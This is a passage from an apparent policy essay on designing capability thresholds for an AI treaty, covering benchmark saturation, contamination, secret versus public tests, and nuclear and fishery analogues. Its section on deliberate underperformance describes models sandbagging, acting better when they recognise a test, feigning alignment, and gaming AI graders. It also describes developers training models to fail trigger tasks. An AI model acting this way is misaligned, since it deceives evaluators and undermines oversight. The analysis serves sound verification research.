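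### When did the model cross the threshold?

The treaty also has to define when a model crosses the threshold. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 under 9 July 2026, and by about the end of that month Zeng and colleagues had raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35%. If the A–B treaty had required a pause at 85% on those games, the parties could argue that the model crossed the threshold on release, when ARC Prize tested it, or when someone discovered the better method.

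The release date fits the physical facts best, because the model didn't change. But if the duty to pause began then, A would have been violating it for weeks before anyone in either country knew it existed. B could call this a material breach and claim a right to suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. The danger may also start before release, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

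The date of the first official test is easy to prove, but the model scored below the threshold that day. Treating this test as final would give A certainty, but then the clause would not cover a model that everyone now knows to be dangerous.

That leaves the date of discovery, which gives A a fair chance to comply. The wording of the A–B clause also supports this date, because a model "achieves" a success rate in a particular run of the test. A clause about any model that "has" a capability would support an earlier date. But the clause doesn't restrict who may run the test. A university in a third country could publish a new method and start the 30-day period before either government had read the paper. The same method might also work on several models, as Zeng and colleagues' did on Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and put both parties over the threshold on the same day.

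A discovery date also gives laboratories a reason not to look for new capabilities in older models. A could reduce this problem by agreeing to retest its older models when a better method appeared. The adapted run of GPT-6 Astra that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. At that price, testing 20 older models would cost about $380,000, a small fraction of the cost of training one.

The duty to pause is probably best read as beginning when A learns of the result, or when B notifies A of it. The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can likewise run from when a provider learns that it will pass the compute threshold. If A had known for months and kept quiet, B could fairly claim that the duty began when A found out.

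Even a well-chosen date wouldn't undo the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer can restrict a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can use the new method. A pause in training would then slow the next model but leave the dangerous one in circulation.

### Deliberate underperformance

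So far the evaluators have been trying to find out what a model can do. But the people running a test, or the model itself, can also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging, and no one can tell from a low score alone which of them, if either, was responsible. ARC Prize had good reasons to use a simple common setup, but GPT-5.6 scored about a third of what OpenAI got with two ordinary settings. A developer that wanted a low score could choose a weak setup and defend it as fair for the same reasons.

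In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists sandbagging by the model among the problems for users of GPT-6.2 Astra to watch for. He also finds that Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. The model could therefore score too low if it holds back during a test, or too high if an AI grades the test.

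A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. For example, when evaluators give A's new model the chance to attack a simulated network, it might do so less often than the previous model did, but its output might mention more often that it is being tested.

The new model may be better behaved, or it may have behaved well because it thought someone was watching, and we can't tell which from the two observations. Asking the model wouldn't help, because a model that behaves well only when watched could also give a reassuring answer.

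Both observations concern what the model chooses to do, while a capability trigger concerns what it can do. But a test of ability works only if the model tries. Counting how often a model remarks on being in a test doesn't measure how much ability the test has missed, because a model might make such remarks and still do its best, or hold back without saying so.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites test recognition as one reason to doubt OpenAI's safety evidence for GPT-6 Astra. The post argues that a model that only pretended to share its developer's aims could still pass many of the published tests. This is an argument about what the tests can rule out and doesn't establish that Astra was pretending. In a treaty dispute, B could make the same argument about almost any reassuring result from A, and A would struggle to answer it with another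 test of the same kind.

Underperformance lowers scores, so it does little to weaken a finding that a model is over the threshold. If a model honestly solves 70 of the 100 tasks, the possibility that it was holding back makes the result more alarming. If it solves 30, that possibility makes the result much less reassuring. B's suspicion is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety, though it shouldn't by itself count as proof that the model is dangerous.

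### Would a fixed budget settle the argument?

The parties could agree in advance how hard evaluators must try. The treaty might fix the software, prompts, number of attempts and spending on testing each model, and count only scores obtained that way. Neither party could then accuse the other of testing its rival's models harder than its own, and a court could at least check whether the evaluators had followed the procedure.

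A fixed procedure also makes results comparable over time. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the second score comes from the adapted setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large rise in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the rest of the 99.95% to the surrounding software. If B saw only the list, it would overestimate how much the models themselves had improved.

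A test with a fixed budget measures what a model can do within that budget, but an attacker can spend more. In ARC Prize's 2024 test, o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. If the threshold had been 85%, o3 would have scored below it under the official procedure, but anyone able to pay for the larger run could have exceeded it. If the cost rose in proportion to the computing, the larger run would have cost at most about $1.7 million, which most governments could afford.

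Money is also a poor measure of effort. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while the run with no extra reasoning cost nearly $50,000 and scored only 35.2%. A $30,000 limit would have allowed only the maximum-effort run, which scored highest of the six standard runs. The adapted run that scored 99.9% cost less than any of the six, so an outsider could have beaten the official score while spending less.

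Evaluators could test at several budgets to see whether the score was still rising. That would be better than relying on a single result, but it can still mislead. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from low to maximum on the standard setup added about 21, 16, 5 and 3 points at successive steps. Anyone extrapolating from those gains would have expected little further improvement, but changing the software then added 37 points.

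The parties might instead set the legal threshold lower to allow for what outsiders could achieve. They would need to know how much lower to set it, and on ARC-AGI-3 the amount needed differs greatly between models. Most of the figures below come from Faisal. The higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list and presumably reflects a setup adapted to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference |
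|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

All three models score below 85% on the standard setup and above 85% on the adapted one. An allowance of 20 points would lower the threshold to 65% and catch Fable and Astra, but miss Argon. To catch all three, the parties would have to set the threshold below 50% on the standard setup. That threshold would also stop a model that scored 50% but could reach only 60% with the best software anyone had found, and its developer would have good reason to object.

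## How long does a test stay valid once a treaty depends on it?

Even a well-chosen threshold on ARC-AGI-3 would have gone out of date within months. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists scores of only 0.1% to 0.5% for four leading AI models. On an adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the first perfect score in November, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. Researchers call a test saturated when leading models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

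FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of mathematics problems, stopped being a useful test nearly as fast. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a version of GPT-5.4, which was current when ARC-AGI-3 launched, solved 50% of the problems in the three lower tiers. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on a corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best score by September was 94%, the writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That month GPT-6 Astra also solved the last top-tier problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

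Some tests are saturated on the day they appear. TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished physics problems that would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. In the paper that introduced the test, GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the problems right, for less than $3 a problem (quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*).

Older tests lasted longer. ARC-AGI-1 remained useful from 2019 to 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a winning score of 24% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, in that year's contest, and Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Faster AI progress is probably part of the reason. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began growing about 90% faster in April 2024.

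Treaties move much more slowly. The United States and Russia agreed to negotiate the New START nuclear treaty in April 2009, signed it a year later and brought it into force in February 2011. That was quick, partly because they could build on an earlier treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force more than four years after signature. Amendments can be slow too. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, agreed in October 2016 to phase down a group of refrigerants called HFCs, but the amendment took effect only in January 2019.

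The table compares these periods with how long three tests lasted. One is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains its retirement.

| Test or treaty | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Launch, March 2026 | First score above 99%, September 2026 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Launch, August 2024 | OpenAI stops reporting scores, February 2026 | 18 |
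| ARC-AGI-2 | Launch, March 2025 | Contest results with a 91% winner, December 2026 | 20 |
| New START | Agreement to negotiate, April 2009 | Entry into force, February 2011 | 22 |
| HFC amendment | Adoption, October 2016 | Entry into force, January 2019 | 26 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opening for signature, January 1993 | Entry into force, April 1997 | 51 |

If A and B had picked ARC-AGI-3 on its launch day and their treaty had taken as long as New START, it would have come into force in January 2028, more than a year after a model first came close to a perfect score. A test of dangerous abilities could last longer if its hardest tasks were far beyond current models, but Anthropic's quick biology tests also stopped being useful.

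### What a saturated test can still show

A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 50 of the 100 cyberattack tasks and A's model solves 98, it has crossed the threshold even if B's model also solves 98. That is enough to open a review under the A–B clause.

But the review might end in a deal that lets training continue until models are much better at cyberattack than they are now. If today's model solves 98 of the suite's 100 tasks, only two are left to show later improvement. A slightly better model and a vastly better one could both score 100, so the parties can't use the suite to set a higher threshold or to measure how far a model has exceeded the old one.

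More detailed records can recover some of the lost information. ARC-AGI-3 caps each game's score at 100%, but the testers also know how many moves the model made. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. For a cyberattack suite, the testers might record how long each break-in took or how often the defenders noticed one. A and B would have to start keeping these records before the scores stopped being useful.

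Switching to a much harder test can create the opposite problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Two successes are too few to show that Astra is better, and the test can't rank the others. A and B would do better to run several suites of different difficulty side by side, so that at least one always gives scores near the middle of its range.

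### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from public Python projects. A model has to change the code to resolve each issue, and automated tests then check the result. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped screen the problems, with three checking each one. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow improvement.

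OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some of the automated tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. Others checked for features that the description had not asked for.

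If all 82 problems were impossible to solve as described, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Such a model could not have reached a treaty threshold of 85%, however capable it was.

Some of the test's questions or answers were in the models' training data, which is called contamination. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for certain problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, about 6% of the test, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the automated tests required but the problem description did not mention. The model appeared to have memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

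In a treaty dispute, each party could cite half of this audit. Suppose the threshold is 75% and party A's model scores 80%. A would argue that leaked answers had inflated the score, and party B would reply that faulty grading had lowered it. Both would be right about the test, and the score alone doesn't show which error was larger.

Experts also disagree about how bad the errors are, even though anyone can read the questions. Epoch AI previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, but now labels the test flawed. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the test. It now recommends a different public test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

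### How testers detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test is to get it to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per problem, while another AI model judged how much each one revealed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the task and the exact fix when given only a problem's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Reciting the material proves that a model saw it, but a model that fails to do so may still have seen it.

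Testers can also look for knowledge that the model didn't get from the test itself. ARC puzzles use numbers to represent colours. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a version of Gemini 3 matched numbers to the right colours, although the prompt didn't explain the code or name the test.

A third method compares scores on exposed and sealed questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has solutions to 237 of the original 290 problems in the lower tiers, while Epoch AI holds out the solutions to the other 53. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 and 42% of the 53, which could suggest a leak. But in the top tier it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. With 53 sealed problems, the gap in the lower tiers would have to be about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation:

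1.96 × √(0.25 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.15

A leak that added ten points to a model's score could go undetected, and ten points could easily put the model over a threshold.

Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't fully prevent models from being trained for it. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model generate tasks similar to the public examples, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, potentially millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not the developers intended it.

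Training on similar puzzles can make a model look better at general reasoning than it is. But a model that has practised on millions of simulated break-ins may really be good at breaking into computers. A could fairly ask a judge to discount a score that came from memorised passwords, but would have a much weaker case if the score came from practice.

A treaty would also change how developers might use leaked test questions. On a public leaderboard, they want high scores. Under a tightening trigger, A's laboratory would want a low score, and it could use leaked questions to train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its other abilities. If A wanted to use an escape trigger, it would want a high score. The parties would therefore have to check for contamination that could raise or lower scores.

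### Should the test be public or secret?

Anyone can check a published test, but developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. A secret test is harder to train on, but the party it binds has to trust that the questions and answers are correct. That trust can be misplaced. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By June, Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42%.

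The ranking of models stayed similar after the corrections, but every model's score rose. If A and B had set a threshold on the original version, the corrections alone could have put a model over it. B would also have had no way to find the errors before they affected its models. But tests involving weapons can't simply be made public, because the tasks might help an attacker.

One compromise is a sealed question bank. A and B would commission a large set of tasks and open a new batch for each test. They could publish a cryptographic hash of each task (a short code computed from the file), which would let anyone check later that the task had not changed. Before the treaty took effect, B could also open 30 tasks at random, check them for faults and discard them. If 10% of the tasks were faulty, B's chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

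The supply of unseen test questions would shrink with use, because A can record the questions when inspectors test a model on A's servers. ARC Prize keeps 55 games for testing models this way and accepts a small risk of leaks. It guards another 55 more tightly and shares them with very few partners.

Freshly written tasks avoid most of this problem. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems for its third round in October. Each AI system had 24 hours between 2 and 5 October to solve them without human help. Thirty experts met on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymised answers, and on 14 October the project published the problems, solutions, referees' reports and system logs. A treaty test run this way would stay secret until it was over, and both parties could then inspect it.

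The method takes a lot of expert labour, and ten problems give an imprecise score. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, so the 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. OpenAI's model had solved five in the previous round, but the problems were different, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier set.

A and B could instead hold the test jointly, with each writing 50 of the 100 tasks. Each would then have some tasks that the other's laboratories had never seen. If A's model did much worse on A's tasks than on B's, that would suggest A had trained it to fail them. But the gap would have to be about 20 percentage points to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. B would also have an incentive to write easy tasks, so that A's models would cross the threshold sooner.

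An outside custodian could write, hold and replace the tasks, but it would need to be independent of the parties it tested. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, but a company whose models it evaluates paid for the test and has most of the answers. A and B could fund a custodian equally and bar both governments from seeing the tasks before use. Finding experts in cyberattack or biology whom both governments trusted would be harder.

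Fresh tasks that are disclosed only after use seem the best basis for a treaty test. A custodian could organise the writing and grading, then show the used tasks to both parties. It could show weapons-related tasks only to a few security-cleared inspectors from each side.

### Replacing a test without changing the agreement

If the treaty itself names the test suite, replacing it requires an amendment. Treaties often avoid this by putting technical details where the parties can change them more easily. New START let a joint commission change the treaty's protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the changes didn't affect substantive rights or obligations. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adjustments don't need ratification and normally take effect six months after the parties receive notice.

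A new test suite could affect substantive obligations, because a model might reach 50% on it more or less easily than on the old one. The parties therefore need to link the scores, which means finding the score on the new suite that represents the same ability as 50% on the old. They can do this by running both suites on the same models and fitting a curve. A common choice is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

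Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the suite, and a is how sharply the suite separates models. Suppose the old suite has a difficulty of 0, the new one has a difficulty of 2, and a is 1 for both. A model with a capability of 0 scores 50% on the old suite but only about 12% on the new one. To keep the limit at the same capability, the parties should lower the threshold from 50% to about 12%. Keeping it at 50% would allow much more capable models than they had agreed to.

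The parties have to link the new suite to the old one while the old one still works. On the same curve, going from 98% to 99.5% takes as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 80%, so a small error near the top could shift the new threshold a long way. A and B might, for instance, agree to start preparing a replacement once any model scores 70%. They should also keep sealed copies of several older models with a range of scores to run both suites on, since companies retire their models.

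Changes to the testing software need the same treatment. When Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the new version its own number, retested key models and stopped showing the old results by default. It also publishes a dated log of changes, including those it doesn't expect to affect scores. B would want at least that much information about any suite whose results could trigger a pause in its training.

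The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same kind of linking to many benchmarks at once. It jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so harder benchmarks can replace easier ones as the easier ones saturate. A and B could use it to anticipate when a suite will stop being useful and check whether a proposed link looks plausible.

Epoch AI's index would make a poor treaty threshold. Its scale is a convention that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model's estimate can change when Epoch AI adds new results for other models. The estimates are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's table of models released up to December 2025, a threshold of 152 would fall inside the confidence intervals of seven models, whose central estimates range from 145 to 154.

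A general index can also rank models differently from a test of the ability the parties care about. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Model | Overall index | Software index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

A limit of 165 on the overall index would stop Astra and allow Fable, while the same limit on the software index would do the opposite. If A and B are worried about cyberattack, they should link one cyberattack suite to another and use the general index only as a check.

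A and B also need a rule in case they can't agree on a replacement suite. While the old suite remains in force, nearly every new model will exceed its threshold, and a party that likes the resulting restrictions has little reason to approve a replacement. A and B could agree on the linking method when they sign, much as some fisheries agreements set a quota formula in advance. They could also let the custodian's replacement take effect unless both object.

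## What happened when earlier treaties depended on disputed measurements?

Governments have attached legal consequences to measurements they couldn't agree on before, as A and B would. They have disagreed over underground explosions, the number of tuna in the southern oceans and the price of frozen chicken. Some of these disputes led to a better measurement and some to a better rule, but in the earliest one the governments left the part that was hard to measure out of the treaty.

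### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion from far away, but scientists could not always tell one from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed letting inspectors visit the sites of suspicious events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

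Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and that neither came from a seismologist. More inspections would have given Washington more assurance, but also more chances to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

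Experts couldn't have chosen the number of inspections from seismic data alone. Suppose that seismologists could narrow each year's ambiguous events down to 20, that one of the 20 was a secret test, and that inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections a year would have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. If the cheating went on for five years, the chances of catching at least one test would be 56% and 88%. Seismologists couldn't measure whether 56% was enough, because that depended on how much a secret test would matter and how tempted Moscow was to cheat.

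The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by an agency that advised the US Congress, took a similar view 25 years later. Nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable, it argues, without judging what level of risk is acceptable. Some explosions will always be too small to detect with confidence, but a total ban could still be worth having if its benefits outweighed the tests that might slip through. (Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force, member states would vote on each request for an inspection.)

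The 50% threshold in the A–B clause is the same kind of number, because the two governments have to decide whether they worry more about false alarms or missed dangers.

Because the treaty left out the difficult category, underground tests, both countries continued them and kept developing new warheads. A and B would make a similar choice if they limited only training compute.

Daley thinks the methods of arms control carry over to AI but the strategic situation may not. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. If A expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage, it would have little reason to accept even three inspections. He also warns that each improvement in monitoring may expose more of the inspected party's secrets. On that view, better tests of A's models could make A less willing to allow testing.

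### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Explosions of that size are easy to detect and to tell apart from earthquakes. But to show a violation, one government had to estimate the yield of the other's explosion from thousands of kilometres away. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, calls this step "remarkably contentious".

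The estimate starts with a record of how much the ground moved at a distant station. Seismologists measure the size of a particular wave, correct it for distance and for local conditions, and average the results from many stations. This gives the explosion's magnitude, M. They then work back to the yield, Y, in kilotons, with a formula of this form:

M = a + b log Y + bias correction

Researchers find the constants a and b by comparing magnitudes with known yields. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests, some French ones and very few Soviet ones, so their formula fitted Nevada, where the United States did most of its testing. The bias correction adjusts for the difference between Nevada and another test site.

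The US government kept its constants secret, but round numbers show how the calculation works. Let a be 4.0 and b be 0.8, and suppose that a Soviet explosion has a magnitude of 6.1. Then:

log Y = (6.1 − 4.0 − bias correction) / 0.8

| Bias correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 0 | 422 kilotons |
| 0.30 | 178 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 154 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 133 kilotons |

The correction should not be zero, because the rock at the two sites is different. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath the test site is hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of waves passing through it. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. The same bomb would therefore produce a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained this in *Physics Today* and noted that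 the US government had published enough yields to fit the formula accurately for Nevada.

Seismologists could estimate the size of the effect by comparing two kinds of wave. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock, while the deeper waves used for most yield estimates go through it. When seismologists compared explosions with surface waves of the same size, the deeper waves from Nevada were weaker by about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. In the table, the same explosion is 28 kilotons over the limit at one end of that range and 17 under it at the other. Expert panels repeatedly advised the US government to use a larger correction, and it did so several times.

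In 1987 President Reagan's administration nevertheless told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, dismissed any bias correction as "at best an educated guess". Its better argument relied on comparing Soviet tests with each other. Analysts can do this accurately whatever the correction should be, because waves from different tests at one site pass through the same rock. About two years after the signing, the largest explosions near Semipalatinsk became markedly bigger, and some analysts inferred that the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit and had then exceeded it.

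The comparison shows that the later explosions were bigger, but not whether they exceeded 150 kilotons. Yields might have risen from 100 to 150 kilotons, for example. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions other possible explanations, including a Soviet decision to move the largest tests there from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. A and B could make the same mistake with AI models, since a reliable finding that a new model is better than the last one doesn't establish that it is over a threshold.

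The Office of Technology Assessment thought the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance. With a correction below 0.35, the best estimates for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests were above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same method put about the same number of American tests above it. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated the six largest explosions near Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 161 kilotons, averaging 149.7.

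An honest country would produce results like these if it tested right up to the limit. American officials often described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that when the best estimate is 150 kilotons, the true yield is between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a lawful test of 150 kilotons has about a 21% chance of measuring over 200. Ten such tests have about a 90% chance of producing at least one reading that high. If the estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, as they were in Nevada, the chance for ten tests would be about 15%.

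Random error doesn't help a cheat much, because nobody can predict its direction and each illegal test adds to the chance of a reading that clearly shows a violation. A systematic error is more dangerous if only one side knows about it. A laboratory has this kind of advantage if it has found a much better way to run its own model and hasn't told the inspectors.

The treaty was not in force throughout this period, though both governments said they would respect its limit. The US Senate had not consented to ratification, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The treaty would have improved those measurements, but only after ratification, when a protocol would have required each country to share geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. Many experts doubted the value of Soviet figures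 that no outsider could check.

The United States and the Soviet Union resolved this circularity in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet site from close by and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The Americans used a technique called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, about ten metres away for a yield near 150 kilotons. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it progressively further up, and the speed at which this happens indicates the yield. The US government put the accuracy at a factor of 1.3. The experiment gave seismologists a Soviet explosion with an independently measured yield, which they could use to check the bias correction.

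A better correction would also apply to past explosions, so if the Soviet Union had been cheating for years, it would have had good reason to keep CORRTEX away from its test site. Its agreement to the experiment was therefore some evidence of compliance.

In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol. It allowed each country to measure the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, either on site or from seismic stations inside the other's territory. The treaty came into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October.

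A and B could calibrate their AI tests jointly, much as the superpowers did, but they would have nothing as definite to calibrate against. A bomb releases a specific amount of energy when it explodes, which radiochemical methods can determine to within about 10%. Everyone in the dispute was trying to estimate that same quantity. A model has no single level of ability, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

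A government can muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but a bigger bomb needs a bigger cavity. Virtually all experts agreed that seismologists could monitor tests above 10 kilotons even if the other side was trying to cheat. Sandbagging, by contrast, may be harder to detect in a more capable model, because that model may be better at hiding what it can do.

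### How many tuna are there?

Nobody can count southern bluefin tuna directly. Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed in 1993 to manage the fishery through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which sets a total allowable catch. By the late 1990s all three accepted that the stock was at its lowest recorded level, but they disagreed about whether it was recovering. In 1998 and 1999 Japan caught extra fish under an "experimental fishing programme", which it said was needed to assess more reliably how far the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand replied that the experiment could endanger the stock.

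In July 1999 the two countries began arbitration against Japan under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. They asked a court in Hamburg to stop the experiment until the arbitrators could sit. Japan answered that the dispute was scientific rather than legal. It proposed six more months of negotiation, after which a panel of independent scientists would settle any remaining disagreements.

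In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that the parties disagreed about points of law as well as the science. The judges said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence". In a separate opinion, Judge Laing listed the questions on which eminent scientists had flatly contradicted each other, including the future size of the breeding stock, the rate at which young fish were joining it and the death rate among juveniles.

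The judges still ordered the three countries to keep to the catch limits they had last agreed (6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand) and to count any experimental catch against those limits. They didn't have to decide who was right about the fish stock to do this. If A and B couldn't agree on whether training may continue during a review, a court could likewise hold them to an earlier limit, if there was one.

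The order lasted less than a year. In August 2000 the arbitrators decided they had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order, so the litigation ended without a ruling on the merits. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) describes almost a decade in which the commission struggled to agree on a total catch because the stock assessments were so uncertain.

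In 2002 the commission's members still couldn't agree on how many fish there were, but they might agree on how to respond to the data, whatever it showed. The commission therefore began working on what Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh (2025), in *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna*, call a management procedure, a rule that sets the catch by applying pre-agreed calculations to specified data.

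The commission's scientists built a set of computer models that covered the range of plausible views about the stock. They tested many candidate formulas on those models, so scientists who disagreed about whether the tuna were recovering could each see how a formula would perform if their own view were right. In 2011 the commission adopted one of the formulas, the Bali Procedure, which guided the quotas for 2012 to 2020.

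Its successor, which the CCSBT adopted in Cape Town in 2019, has this structure:

next quota = current quota × (1 + catch-rate term + breeding-stock term) × young-fish term

The catch-rate term uses a four-year average of how much Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing. For the breeding-stock term, scientists look for parents, offspring and half-siblings in the DNA of thousands of fish, because two sampled fish are more likely to be related when the breeding population is smaller. Japan was one of the countries in the old dispute and its fleet supplies the catch-rate data, but the other two terms rely on genetic samples, which would be harder for a fleet to distort.

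For the young-fish term, researchers take a tiny piece of tissue from each of several thousand two-year-old tuna and release them alive. A year later they sample three-year-olds from the catch and look for matching DNA. The more matches they find, the smaller the population must be:

number of fish = fish tagged × fish sampled later / matches

In 2017 this gave 6,480 × 11,932 / 67, or about 1.15 million fish. The formula uses a weighted average of recent years, with more weight on years with more matches. If the average is between 1 million and 2.6 million, the young-fish term is 1 and has no effect on the quota. The first three estimates were 2.27, 1.15 and 1.14 million, and their weighted average was about 1.29 million, so the term had no effect.

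An average of 0.8 million, 20% below the lower bound, would multiply the quota by 0.8^1.5, a cut of about 28%. An average 20% above the upper bound would multiply it by 1.2^0.25, a rise of less than 5%. The members had decided before they knew who would gain or lose that a low average should change the quota much more than a high one. They also limited each change to 3,000 tonnes. A 28% cut to an 18,000-tonne quota would be about 5,100 tonnes, but the fleets would lose only 3,000 at first.

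The scientific committee still carries out a full stock assessment every three years, but doesn't use it to calculate the quota. This separation is probably the most useful part of the design, because it lets the fishery operate while committee members argue about the assessment.

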